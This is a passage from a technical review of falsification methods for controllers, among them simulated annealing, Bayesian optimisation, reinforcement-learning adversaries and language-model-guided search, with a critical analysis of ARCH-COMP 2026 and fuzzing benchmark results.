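W also needs limits on wind strength, because a counterexample is useless if no lander could survive its winds. Suppose the lander's engine can slow its descent at no more than 2 metres per second squared in still air. In a steady downdraught that accelerates the lander downwards at 3 metres per second squared, no controller can slow it down.

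*Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with cruise control that must keep a safe distance from the car in front. If the car in front may drive backwards on a highway, no cruise control can be safe and finding a violation is trivial. The paper therefore writes the limits on that car's behaviour as STL formulas too. A second learned policy drives the car in front and is trained to make the cruise control break its rule while keeping to these limits.

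The limits are ranked by priority. If the adversary respects all of them, its reward at the end of the run is the score of the violation, ρ(¬φ), restricted to the range from ρ_min to ρ_max. If it breaks one, its reward is the sum of ρ_min for that limit and ρ_min for every other limit of equal or lower priority, even those it respected. With three limits of different priority, breaking the second gives 2ρ_min. Since ρ_min is negative, this is worse than any reward the adversary could get by respecting all the limits, so it gains nothing by breaking the limit.

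Limiting the strength of each gust may not keep the whole sequence plausible. Suppose W allows any gust up to the strength that 95 per cent of real gusts stay below, and the search picks 20 downward gusts in a row at that limit. Each is plausible by itself, but if gusts were independent, the chance of 20 in a row at least that strong would be 0.05²⁰, or about one in 10²⁶. Real gusts are not independent, so the true chance would be higher, but a tester should still consider how likely the whole sequence is.

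Corso and colleagues describe a way to include this in the search. The tester specifies a probability density p(x) for a whole sequence of disturbances x, based on data or expert knowledge. While the score c(x) is at or above a safety threshold ε, the search minimises the score, and once it is below ε, the search looks for a more likely failure:

$$c'(x)=\begin{cases}c(x) & \text{if } c(x)\ge\varepsilon\\ -p(x) & \text{if } c(x)<\varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

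Ranking failures by their probability p favours a failure in ordinary weather over one in a freak storm. The ranking depends on a believable estimate of p, which is hard to get because data on rare combinations of gusts are scarce. It also doesn't show whether a better controller could have avoided the failure.

The exact input limits matter because searches often end up at them. Ramezani notes that extreme input values are known to falsify specifications often. In one competition benchmark, the throttle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. The tool ARIsTEO found violations with throttle values just under the limit, but the file format rounded them to exactly 61.2, and the checking program rejected them as invalid. Khandait and colleagues concluded that the team's results and the program's rejection were both correct.

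### When the same setting gives different scores

If the simulator adds random turbulence that is not part of w, the same w gives a different score in each run. The optimiser then needs a single number to summarise all the scores that a setting could produce. It could minimise their average, or a low quantile such as the value that 5 per cent of runs score at or below. It could also maximise the probability of a negative score, which for a given w is

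$$p_{\text{neg}}(w)=\Pr\big[\rho(\varphi,\xi)<0 \mid w\big].$$

These can lead to very different settings. Here are three for the lander, with invented numbers:

| Setting | Scores | Mean | 5% quantile | Probability of a negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady downdraught | always 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Frequent gusts | 0.4 in 90% of runs, −0.4 in 10% | 0.32 | −0.4 | 10% |
| Rare strong gusts | 0.4 in 98% of runs, −1 in 2% | 0.37 | 0.4 | 2% |

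A search that minimises the mean selects the steady downdraught, where the lander always comes close to the speed limit but never exceeds it. The search could use all its simulations there without finding a violation. Violations occur only in the other two settings, which have higher means because the lander usually does well in them.

Ranking by the 5 per cent quantile correctly puts the frequent gusts first as the most dangerous, but it puts the steady downdraught above the rare strong gusts, because failures in 2 per cent of runs don't affect that quantile. Ranking by the 1 per cent quantile would put the rare gusts first, with a score of −1. The probability of a negative score orders all three by how often the controller fails, but it doesn't measure how badly.

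That probability is also the hardest of the three to search with. If the tester runs each setting 20 times, there is a 67 per cent chance of seeing no failure under the rare gusts. The estimate is then zero, the same as for the steady downdraught, and the optimiser has no more information than it would get from the yes-or-no check that the robustness score was meant to replace. Repeated runs also limit how many settings the tester can try. The competition allows 1,500 simulations per attempt, enough for only 75 settings at 20 runs each.

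Some search methods estimate the average score at each setting by design. Shahrooei and colleagues, for example, model each observed score as the true score for that setting plus normally distributed noise centred on zero. This model suits small measurement errors, but not a lander that scores 0.4 in most runs and −0.4 in the rest. The tester should therefore keep the score of every run, whatever the optimiser minimises, because one negative score is a counterexample even if the setting's average is high.

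To reproduce that counterexample, the tester needs the random seed, the number that starts the simulator's random-number generator. Adding the seed to w makes the score repeatable, but it doesn't help the search improve on a result, because even adjacent seeds, such as 41 and 42, produce unrelated gusts. Searching over the gusts themselves would give neighbouring settings similar weather, but the search would have to choose many more numbers than if it varied only a few initial conditions.

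## Which methods search for the minimum?

A falsifier chooses each new set of environment parameters w using the runs it has already simulated. The main search methods differ in how much they keep from those runs. Simulated annealing keeps one setting and its score. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the runs, and a language model can also use the formula and the names of the inputs.

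### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing takes its name from the slow cooling of hot metal. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, describe a standard version for falsification. For the lander, the steps are:

1. Pick a random w from W, simulate the descent and compute the score ρ. If it is negative, stop, because w is a counterexample.
2. Change w slightly, for example by making one gust a little stronger, and simulate again. Stop if the new score ρ′ is negative.
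3. If ρ′ is lower than ρ, move to the new setting.
4. Otherwise, move there with probability $e^{-(\rho'-\rho)/T}$, where T is a positive number called the temperature, and stay put the rest of the time.
5. Lower the temperature and go back to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, start again from a new random w, until the simulation budget runs out.

Step 4 lets the search leave a point where every small change raises the score but no violation exists. Suppose a change would raise the score from 0.10 to 0.15. The search accepts it 61 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but less than 1 per cent of the time at 0.01. The search therefore explores widely at first and settles as the temperature falls.

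The right temperature depends on the units of the score. If a tester multiplies every margin by 100 and leaves T at 0.1, the chance of accepting that same step drops from 61 per cent to almost zero, and the search can only go downhill. Where the score is flat, the search accepts every move and wanders at random, as it would among the upright touchdowns in the earlier tilt example, which all scored +10.

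Ghosh and colleagues object that such heuristics use no information from previous simulations. That is a little too strong, since the current score affects the next move, but the search does discard all other runs and may simulate almost the same descent twice.

### Predicting the score of an untried setting

Bayesian optimisation keeps all the runs and fits a model to them, usually a Gaussian process. For any untried w, the model gives a predicted value m(w) and a standard deviation s(w) that shows how uncertain the prediction is. The tester first chooses a kernel k(w, w′), a function that states how closely the values at two settings should be related. After n runs with results y, and with measurement noise of standard deviation σ, the prediction is

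$$m_n(w)=k_n(w)\,(K_n+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y,\qquad s_n^2(w)=k(w,w)-k_n(w)\,(K_n+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_n(w)^{\top}.$$

Here $k_n(w)$ is the vector of kernel values between w and each earlier setting, $K_n$ is the matrix of kernel values between each pair of earlier settings, and I is the identity matrix.

For example, suppose there has been only one run, it scored 0.4 with no noise, and the kernel is $e^{-d^2/2}$, where d is the distance between two settings. At a distance of 1 from that run, the predicted score is 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.80. At a distance of 3, the prediction is almost 0 with a standard deviation of almost 1, because the run gives almost no information about a setting that far away.

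To choose the next test, Ghosh and colleagues start from a known rule that uses the lower confidence bound:

$$w_{n+1}=\arg\min_{w\in W}\; m_n(w)-\beta^{1/2}s_n(w).$$

The bound is low where the model predicts a low score or is very uncertain, so the search divides its runs between promising settings and unexplored ones. With $\beta^{1/2}=2$, the bound in the example is 0.4 at the tested setting, −1.35 at a distance of 1 and −2.0 at a distance of 3, so the second test would be far from the first.

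### One model for each predicate

The usual kernels assume that the modelled function is smooth, but the minima and maxima in a robustness score create kinks. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a separate Gaussian process to each predicate's margin. They write the formula as a tree with the predicates as its leaves and a minimum or maximum at each branching point. The program calculates a lower bound for each leaf and passes these bounds up the tree, taking the minimum at an "and" and the maximum at an "or". The result at the top is a lower bound on the whole score, and the next test uses the w where this bound is lowest. This works because a minimum or maximum returns one of its inputs unchanged.

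Suppose a lander must touch down at no more than 0.5 metres per second and with a tilt of no more than 10 degrees. The score is the smaller of the speed margin and the tilt margin, with the tilt margin divided by 10 degrees. Two untried settings might look like this:

| Setting | Speed margin, predicted | Speed margin, lower bound | Tilt margin, predicted | Tilt margin, lower bound | Lower bound on score |
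|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady downdraught | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| Late crosswind | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The search tests the late crosswind next. Its predicted score of 0.2 is higher than the downdraught's 0.05, but the tilt in a crosswind is so uncertain that a violation is quite possible. After the run, both models receive a new measurement. A search that recorded only the final score would discard the larger of the two margins.

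The tree suits the lander's main rule less well. Ghosh and colleagues allow only "not", "and" and "or" in their formulas, and each predicate is a function of the whole trajectory, so any "always" has to be inside a predicate. But the lander's "or" is inside its "always", and the rule compares height and speed at the same moment. Using the lowest height margin and the lowest speed margin of the whole run instead would give descent A, the correct landing, a score of −0.8, because it was fastest and lowest at different moments. A tree that preserved the rule's meaning would need two predicates for every recorded moment, each with its own model, which makes 1,600 models for a run of 800 steps. The tester could instead model 0.5 − v and h − 1 together as a single predicate, but that brings back the kinks.

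### The bound for a negated predicate

An implication contains a "not", and this is an easy place to make a mistake. Suppose a predicate's margin μ lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. Changing the sign reverses the order:

$$l\le\mu\le u\quad\Longrightarrow\quad -u\le-\mu\le-l .$$

The lower bound for "not μ" is therefore −u, the negative of the original predicate's upper bound. If l is −0.5 and u is 0.1, the negated margin could be as low as −0.1, so a violation is still possible. A program that just flips the sign of l would return a lower bound of +0.5 and could classify the system as safe.

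Ghosh and colleagues write that each leaf's lower bound goes into the tree. Their proof is correct if a leaf such as −μ has its own model, because that model's lower bound is −u, where u is the upper bound on μ. Someone who fits a model to μ and negates it afterwards needs the upper bound on μ instead of the lower one.

### Results with separate models

Ghosh and colleagues first tested the idea on a function with one input, the larger of sin w + 0.65 and cos w + 0.65 for w between 0 and 10. Its minimum is only about −0.06, so a search that stops slightly to one side of it finds no violation. They repeated the search 15 times with different starting samples. With separate models for the sine and the cosine, the search converged to the minimum in about 5 iterations every time. With a single model of the whole function, it needed more than 35 iterations, and in 5 of the 15 runs it had not converged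 after 50.

The next experiment simulated a car that has to stop before an obstacle. A faulty sensor reports the obstacle's position at 100 time steps, and the search chooses all 100 readings. Over 10 repetitions with 250 simulations each, the worst score averaged −0.0138 for Bayesian optimisation and −0.0067 for random sampling. The search also did better with all 100 inputs than when they were compressed into fewer. The rule has only one predicate, so this experiment doesn't test the tree. The controller was a simple linear formula, not a trained network.

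The other two tests used controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Each search ran 200 simulations and was again repeated 10 times. In the first test, a robot arm must reach a target or at least avoid rotating unnecessarily, and the search varies six numbers. The worst score averaged −0.1283 with separate models and −0.1212 with a single model. The difference is small, but the separate models' scores varied less between repetitions (a standard deviation of 0.0006 against 0.0042), and they found more counterexamples. Random sampling found no counterexamples in some repetitions.

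In the second example, the car must climb out of a valley. Five numbers varied, and the rule had the form μ₁ ∨ (μ₂ ∧ μ₃). For a controller trained with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, the average worst scores were −0.5435 with separate models and −0.3902 with a single model. The single model found even fewer counterexamples than random sampling because its poor fit to the score misdirected the search.

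The paper reports an average worst score of −0.04379 for random sampling on this task, which is hard to reconcile with random sampling finding more counterexamples than the single model. A misplaced decimal point would explain this, since −0.4379 would lie between the other two results.

### When the search amounts to a proof

The next test is always the setting with the lowest bound. If even that bound is above zero, the bound is above zero everywhere in W, and no allowed w breaks the rule. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this conclusion is correct with probability at least 1 − δ under these conditions:

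- Each predicate's margin, as a function of w, has a norm of at most a known number Bᵢ. The norm depends on the kernel and is large for functions with narrow spikes.
- The measurement noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, which means that large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution, or rarer.
- The search finds the true minimum of the bound over W at each step.
- The width of the bounds is at least

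$$\sqrt{\beta_n}=B+4\sigma\sqrt{J_n+1-\ln\delta},$$

where B is the sum of all the Bᵢ, and Jₙ measures how much information the runs so far provide about the margins, added up over all of them.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. A tester with only black-box access cannot read off Bᵢ, and a value that is too small makes the bounds too narrow. If a lander fails only in a narrow band of wind speeds, the true norm is large, and a model with a modest Bᵢ could certify the whole range as safe after sampling only on either side of the band. The theorem cannot apply to the final tilt of a lander that either rocks back upright or topples, because the tilt jumps between the two outcomes, and a function with a jump has no finite norm under the usual smooth kernels.

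The third condition is also an idealisation. Ghosh and colleagues suggest starting local searches from many random points or using a standard global optimiser, but either method may miss the lowest point.

A second theorem says how long the search may take. After enough runs, the lowest score found is within ε of the true minimum with high probability, so the system is safe if that lowest score is above ε. The number of runs n must satisfy

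$$\frac{n}{\beta_n\gamma_n}\ \ge\ \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where C is a constant that depends on the noise and γₙ is the most information that the measurements from n runs could provide. Halving ε quadruples the right-hand side. Because β and γ also grow with n, the number of runs more than quadruples. The experiments report counterexamples only, with no completed proof, so they do not show whether the required number is affordable.

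### Mixing cheap and expensive simulators

Another way to save time is to run some tests on a faster, less accurate simulator. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, an earlier version of the 2024 study of lunar landers, were by their own account the first to do this for falsification. They assume that the accurate simulator's score is a multiple of the cheap one's plus a correction:

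$$\rho_{\text{high}}(w)=\eta\,\rho_{\text{low}}(w)+\rho_{\text{gap}}(w).$$

A Gaussian process models the correction, and the program estimates η from the data. For each possible test, the method estimates how much the result would reduce the uncertainty about where the minimum is, then divides this by the amount of computation the simulator needs. Suppose a rough run is expected to give 0.3 units of information for 1 unit of computation, and an accurate run is expected to give 1 unit of information for 5 units of computation. The rough run is the better choice because it gives 0.3 units of information per unit of computation, compared with 0.2 for the accurate run.

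They compared two variants. In the first, the cheap simulator added random noise to the states, and in the second, it rounded them to two decimal places. They assumed the 5-to-1 cost ratio without measuring it. The table gives the lowest score found, averaged over 10 experiments:

| Task | Noisy cheap simulator | Rounded cheap simulator | Standard Bayesian optimisation | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
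| Cart-pole | −0.1023 | −0.1023 | −0.0994 | −0.0980 |
| Mountain car | −0.05351 | −0.05354 | −0.05144 | −0.04176 |
| Lunar lander | −0.3616 | −0.4920 | −0.5513 | −0.2910 |

On cart-pole, all four methods reached nearly the same score, so the task hardly distinguishes them. On the lander, standard Bayesian optimisation on the accurate simulator found the worst violations. The mixed searches found less severe ones but used roughly 20 per cent fewer accurate simulations. The paper reports no standard deviations for these averages. It also models the whole score with one process per simulator, even though its rules join several conditions, which gives their scores the kinks that the tree was designed to avoid.

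The lander result provides little evidence about how the search would handle a rule like "slow down near the ground". As in the 2024 study, the specification limits only horizontal position, tilt and spin, with no near-ground condition, so the search never had to bring the lander down before a limit applied. The paper also lists four discrete actions for the lander, such as firing the main engine, but reports training the controller with deep deterministic policy gradient, a method for continuous actions. The simulator also has a continuous version, so the description may be wrong, but a reader cannot tell which version the search tested.

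In the 2024 study, Shahrooei and colleagues replaced the assumed costs with measured ones. They multiplied the ratio of running times by the similarity between the two simulators' trajectories, which reduces the cost advantage of a fast but inaccurate simulator. For the lander, a run on the accurate simulator cost 4.53 times as much as one on the crudest. Compared with using the accurate simulator alone, searches that mixed simulators cut the cost of each confirmed counterexample by 65 to 69 per cent on the lander and 32 to 50 per cent on cart-pole.

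Per iteration, however, the mixed searches usually found less. In every task except the lander, Bayesian optimisation on the accurate simulator found more genuine counterexamples in the same number of iterations. Two refinements of Bayesian optimisation did better still in some tasks:

- TuRBO-1 searches only inside a box around the best setting so far. The box doubles in size after several successes in a row and halves after several failures. This method found the most counterexamples on cart-pole and in two of the three driving tasks.
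- πBO gives extra weight to regions where an expert expects failures, and the weight fades as results come in. Shahrooei and colleagues put the extra weight on the edges of W, and the method found the most counterexamples on the lander.

### Replacing the controller with a cheap program

Sometimes the neural network takes longer to run than the physics. When Shi and colleagues tested a simulated self-driving car, the network accounted for 79 per cent of the running time. Their tool, Synthify, replaces it during the search with a linear program. For the car, this is a single line that computes the steering from the heading angle η and the distance d from the centre of the road:

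$$\delta = 0.207\,\eta-0.313\,d-0.272 .$$

Synthify finds the three coefficients by repeatedly adding random noise to them, comparing the program's outputs with the network's, and moving the coefficients in the directions that brought the outputs closer. It then uses simulated annealing to search for violations with the program in control. Each time it finds one, it repeats the run with the real network. If the network obeys the rule in that run, the violation is spurious, and Synthify uses the run to adjust the coefficients.

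Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo, an established tool that ran simulated annealing on the real network. They used eight simulated systems, with 50 attempts per experiment and 10 repetitions. Synthify found a violation in every attempt, while PSY-TaLiRo found one in 54.5 per cent of attempts on average and never succeeded on three of the systems. On the other five, Synthify was 5.6 times faster on average.

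Both tools had the same number of attempts, so speed alone cannot explain Synthify's higher success rate. That rate dropped to 51.7 per cent when Shi and colleagues removed the linear program, so the program must help the search in some other way. Perhaps a linear controller produces a smoother score that simulated annealing can follow more easily.

When a rule joins many limits with "and", a search tends to break the easiest limit repeatedly and ignore the others. To counter this, Synthify works on one limit at a time. It picks the limit at random in 90 per cent of cases and otherwise picks the one with the lowest score so far. The violations it found covered 83.9 per cent of the individual limits on average, compared with 35.3 per cent for PSY-TaLiRo. Without this step, Synthify still succeeded in every attempt but covered only 46 per cent of the limits.

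Shi and colleagues took the eight systems from a collection of 15, leaving out the seven whose controllers had never broken their rules in earlier experiments. The results therefore apply to controllers that already fail fairly readily. Checking against the real network removes violations that only the linear program commits, but it cannot reveal violations that only the network commits, because the search does not return them for checking. If a trained network behaves sensibly almost everywhere but strangely in one small region, a three-coefficient imitation would look safe. Shi and colleagues also expect difficulty with controllers that take images as input.

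### Adversaries that react during the run

The searches described so far choose every gust before the descent begins. A reinforcement-learning falsifier instead trains a second policy that observes the lander and chooses each gust during the descent. Qin and colleagues trained an adversarial driver against a cruise controller in the same way. The recorded sequence of gusts is the counterexample.

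A reward that arrives only at the end of the run makes it hard for the adversary to learn which of several hundred gusts mattered. For an "always" rule, the tester can spread the reward over the run without changing its total. Let mₜ be the lowest value that the score has reached by step t, and pay the adversary the drop at each step:

$$r_t=m_{t-1}-m_t,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t=m_0-m_T=m_0-\rho .$$

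In descent B, the larger of the two margins was 2, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 at the four recorded moments. The adversary would earn 1.5, then 0.7, then 0, for a total of 2.2. If every run starts from the same value, the run with the highest total reward also has the lowest score. The adversary also needs to observe mₜ, because the same position and speed could earn different rewards depending on mₜ.

This arrangement can partly overcome masking. When the lander is above one metre and too fast, a gust that increases its speed brings the adversary no immediate reward. But the adversary learns to maximise its total reward, so it can find that extra speed at two metres leads to a larger reward below one metre. Learning this takes many runs, and each one counts against the simulation budget.

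### Searching without the score

A search can also aim directly at the forbidden states. Suppose a lander passed a height of 0.8 metres at 0.4 metres per second. Speeds above 0.5 metres per second violate the rule at that height, so the tester might target 0.6, which is 0.2 faster. If starting 1 metre per second faster adds about 0.1 metres per second at that height, the tester simulates a descent that starts 2 metres per second faster, measures how far it still is from the target and repeats the correction.

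The sensitivity networks of Goyal and colleagues estimate how a change in the initial state moves the trajectory, which is the kind of information this method needs. The method never compares metres with metres per second, so it avoids the problem of units. However, someone has to choose the target, and the estimate is reliable only for small changes. It fails where neighbouring descents diverge, such as when one lander topples and the next does not.

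A search that uses only pass or fail results has nothing to guide it until it finds its first failure. If one setting in 10,000 fails, random sampling takes 10,000 runs on average to find a failure. Once the tester has one setting that passes and one that fails, they can try the midpoint, keep the half that still has a pass at one end and a failure at the other, and repeat. Ten runs locate a boundary between safe and unsafe to within a thousandth of the original distance. A misleading score also cannot affect a pass/fail search, which is why the constant score of Lidén Eddeland and colleagues did so well on the system built to mislead an optimiser.

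### Language models that read the formula

An ordinary optimiser adjusts the throttle without any information about what that input means. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead give a language model what an engineer would look at: the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent tests with their scores. For each test, the prompt also includes some of the output values and the critical time, with the values at that moment. For descent A, the prompt would show that the score of 0.1 came from a speed of 0.4 at a height of 0.8 metres. The model replies with one new setting, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

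GPT-5 mini searched for violations of 21 rules from the yearly competition. On six of them, it found a violation with its first simulation in all ten attempts. A numerical optimiser has no information at that point and could only do this by luck. One of the six rules was that a car must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds, which random testing never broke in ten attempts. The model tried full throttle first, which is the obvious choice for anyone who knows what a throttle does.

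It did badly where the names reveal little. For the neural network that controls a levitating magnet, it broke the basic rule in only one of ten attempts, whereas random testing succeeded in all ten with about 39 simulations on average. It also never broke two of the four rules about gear changes. Neither it nor random testing broke a looser version of the magnet rule, which is harder to violate. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues limited it to 100 simulations to save money, compared with 1,500 for the other tools, so it might have succeeded in some of these cases with more simulations.

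The competition's models and rules have been public for years, so the language model's training data may include them, or even their solutions. For a new lander, the language model could infer from the names alone that an altimeter reading too high delays the final braking. The names would not reveal a flaw specific to one trained network, so the language model has to rely on the same scores as any other optimiser to find it.

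## Does minimising the score find more failures than random testing?

Sometimes it does, mainly on rules that very few inputs break. In the 2026 falsification competition, random testing, which does not use the score, broke more than half of the rules in every trial. On a few other rules, it found no violations in ten trials, while a guided search found them in most trials.

### How the competition works

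Khandait and colleagues compare eight tools with uniform random testing, which draws each input from the allowed range and ignores earlier results. Each team runs its tool ten times on each rule, and a run ends at the first violation or after 1,500 simulations. The teams use their own computers, so they compare the number of simulations instead of hours.

An independent program checks whether the submitted inputs were within the limits, whether they really cause a violation of the rule, and whether the reported score is consistent with that result.

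This checking began in 2021. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule that one team had copied incorrectly and a file that gave the maximum brake value as 350 instead of 325. The checking program itself had inherited the wrong time limits for one rule and rejected correct results from other teams. Because different versions of the simulation software can give slightly different numbers, Ernst and colleagues also accepted some reported violations with small positive scores. For the rule that a car must stay below a speed of 120, they accepted scores up to 1.2, so a drive that peaked at 119 could count as a violation.

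### What random testing found

The results cover 21 rules besides the F-16's in the version of the 2026 competition where teams choose the shape of the inputs. Random testing broke 12 of them in all ten trials, four in some trials and five in none. The table shows eight of the 21, with the number of successful trials out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those trials. ForeSee is the tool that measures one part of a formula at a time, and ConBO-LS is a form of Bayesian optimisation in the tool Ψ-TaLiRo.

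| Rule | Random | ForeSee | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 s (AT2) | 10 (7.6) | 7 (52.4) | 10 (9.7) |
| Car: speed stays below 120 for 20 s (AT1) | 0 | 8 (472.6) | 0 |
| Car: if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 (251.3) | 10 (252.4) | 9 (544.6) |
| Five cars: gap between the last two reaches 15 within every 30 s | 10 (15.4) | 0 | 10 (20.2) |
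| Five cars: a 5 s period with a gap of at least 8 begins within every 30 s | 0 | 8 (522.8) | 0 |
| Magnet: position settles near its target | 10 (38.6) | 10 (72.9) | 10 (366.9) |
| Magnet: same rule, wider tolerance | 0 | 9 (326.1) | 0 |
| Steam condenser: pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random testing took 7.6 simulations on average to break AT2, so roughly one random input in eight breaks it. When failures are that common, a search gains little from using the score. For AT1, by contrast, if all ten random trials ran to the limit, 15,000 random simulations produced no violation, which suggests that fewer than one random input in 5,000 would break the rule. CRLFal, a tool that uses reinforcement learning, found a violation in every trial, after 31 simulations on average.

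ForeSee broke the wider magnet rule in nine trials, while random testing never did. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large about once in 8,000 comparisons. But ForeSee never broke the rule about a gap of 15, which random testing broke after about 15 simulations.

CRLFal provides the best evidence for guided search. Its team tested it on the 16 rules for the single car and the five cars, using the piecewise-constant inputs that the other version of the competition requires. It succeeded in 158 of 160 trials with at most 100 simulations each. With the same rules and input type, random testing succeeded in 136 of 160 trials with up to 1,500 simulations each.

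For the F-16's ground-avoidance rule, four of the compared methods reported violations in all ten trials, after averages of 46 to 389 simulations. Part-X, another optimiser in Ψ-TaLiRo, found none in ten trials. The checking program doesn't support the F-16 model, so nobody has independently confirmed the four results. They are also surprisingly good compared with results from 2021, when trials stopped after 300 simulations. S-TaLiRo, on which Ψ-TaLiRo is based, broke the rule in 7 of 50 trials that year, and another tool, Breach, did so in 1 of 50. The larger budget can't fully explain the improvement, because a search that needs 46 simulations on average would usually have finished within 300.

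### Is it the score that helps?

A tool can beat random testing for reasons unrelated to the score. The car violates AT1 only if the throttle stays high long enough for it to reach 120. Uniform sampling rarely picks a high value several times in a row, but a program that tries extreme values will quickly produce such an input. Breach starts every search with up to 64 inputs made only of extreme values. In the 2021 competition, it violated AT1 in all 50 trials after an average of 11 simulations, before its optimiser had started.

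GLLMPro, a new entrant in 2026 that uses GPT-5 to generate inputs, violated AT1 in the first simulation of all ten trials, before it had any scores to learn from. Like the language model described earlier, it may have relied on the names of the inputs or on published results.

A guided search can be slow for reasons other than the score. On 11 of the 12 rules that random testing always broke, it needed fewer simulations on average than ConBO-LS. But ConBO-LS samples 100 points before it starts to optimise, so most of its violations of AT2 came before the score had any influence. The difference between 7.6 and 9.7 simulations is mostly luck, because the number of random draws needed varies so much that an average over ten trials is typically off by about a third.

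A fair test of the score would therefore also compare it with a program that tries extreme values and, ideally, with the same optimiser using an uninformative score. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues made the second comparison with their constant score. The additive version did much better on the fourth-gear rule, and since the optimiser was the same, the difference must come from the score.

### Budgets, failed trials and input limits

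In the competition, ConBO-LS had 1,500 simulations for all of a model's rules together, while most other tools had 1,500 for each rule. It also searched for violations of all those rules at once, which partly explains why it took 367 simulations to break the basic magnet rule.

Trial results can also leave out work done beforehand. FlexiFal fits a decision tree to simulated runs, and the size of its starting data set was chosen by trial and error to find the smallest that still led to a violation. The results don't appear to include the simulations this took. The hand-written functions in ATheNA raise a similar problem.

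Khandait and colleagues average the number of simulations over successful trials only, which can make a search that often fails look efficient. One rule for the five cars requires every car to keep more than 7.5 from the next. With the prescribed inputs, ATheNA needed 47 simulations on average when it succeeded, and random testing needed 397. But ATheNA succeeded in only three of ten trials and random testing in six. With s successes and an average of n simulations in each, and 1,500 simulations for every failed trial, the cost of one violation is

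$$\frac{s\,n+1500\,(10-s)}{s}.$$

This gives about 3,550 simulations for ATheNA and 1,400 for random testing, so the order reverses.

Restricting the inputs can also reverse the ranking. In the table, random testing finds a violation of the basic magnet rule faster than ForeSee or ConBO-LS. When the target position had to consist of exactly three constant segments, random testing took 277 simulations on average, ForeSee 127 and ConBO-LS 76. On the rule with the wider tolerance, the same change cut ForeSee's lead from nine trials against none to five against four. Two tools that use different input shapes are in effect searching different sets W, so comparing their results gives little evidence about which search is better.

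Ten trials are also too few to detect anything but large differences between methods. Random testing found a violation of AT2 in all ten trials and ForeSee found one in seven, but two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about one time in five. The 2021 competition ran 50 trials of up to 300 simulations, which gives the same maximum of 15,000 simulations per rule as ten trials of 1,500. Running more, shorter trials gives a better estimate of the success rate but can miss rarer failures.

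Finally, the rules must be hard enough to separate the methods but still possible to break. With the prescribed inputs, random testing broke the third-gear rule after 1.5 simulations on average, which leaves little room for improvement. No method broke the steam-condenser rule in 2026, so it can't be used to rank them either, although three tools broke it in at least 48 of 50 trials in 2021, when teams could choose the input shape. One of them, zlscheck, calculated the slope of the score from the model's equations and needed 2.1 simulations on average. Its success is good evidence that the score can guide a search, but it depended on rewriting each model by hand in a special programming language, which a black-box tester could not do.

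### Few of the controllers are learned

Only two of the models in the competition, the magnet and the steam condenser, have neural-network controllers, and together they account for four of the 30 rules. The F-16, the car and the pacemaker use conventional control logic. CRLFal's team reported no results for either neural controller, so its excellent record is not direct evidence of how well it finds failures in learned controllers.

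Results on the four rules with learned controllers are mixed. With free input shapes, random testing always found a violation of the basic magnet rule, and ForeSee had a clear advantage on the wider magnet rule. No tool with reported results found a violation of the other two. In eight of ten trials with the prescribed inputs, random testing found a violation of a third magnet rule, which combines several requirements about how the position settles. These results are too few to support a general claim about learned controllers.

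### Tests of reinforcement-learning agents

Fuzz testing starts with ordinary inputs, makes small changes to them and usually builds on the ones that look most promising. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five fuzzing methods with random testing on trained neural networks. The networks controlled an underpowered car that must climb out of a valley (MountainCar), a two-legged robot (BipedalWalker) and a self-driving car in a detailed city simulator (CARLA). The researchers gave each method 12 hours per run and repeated every run with five random seeds.

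The fuzzers look for "crashes", which include failing to reach a goal in time. They use signals such as reward or novelty instead of an STL robustness score, so the study tests whether guidance helps in general but doesn't show how well a robustness score would have done.

Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completed the task from the same starting conditions. This excludes terrain that no robot could cross, but it may also exclude some avoidable crashes, because the second policy can fail where a better one would succeed.

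The table gives averages per run for the two harder tasks. "Kinds" is the number of groups a clustering program sorted the recorded crash trajectories into.

| Method | Walker: tests run | Walker: crashes | Walker: crashes per 100 tests | Walker: kinds | CARLA: crashes | CARLA: kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 | 13.0 | 291 | 2.0 |
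| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 77 | 8.4 |

Random testing came second on the walker, ahead of four methods designed to beat it. It also came second on MountainCar, where it found 5,731 crashes and MDPFuzz found 5,861. Its main advantage is speed, because choosing the next test takes almost no time. On the walker, QDFuzz found three times as many crashes per test as random testing, but it ran less than a third as many tests and found fewer crashes in total.

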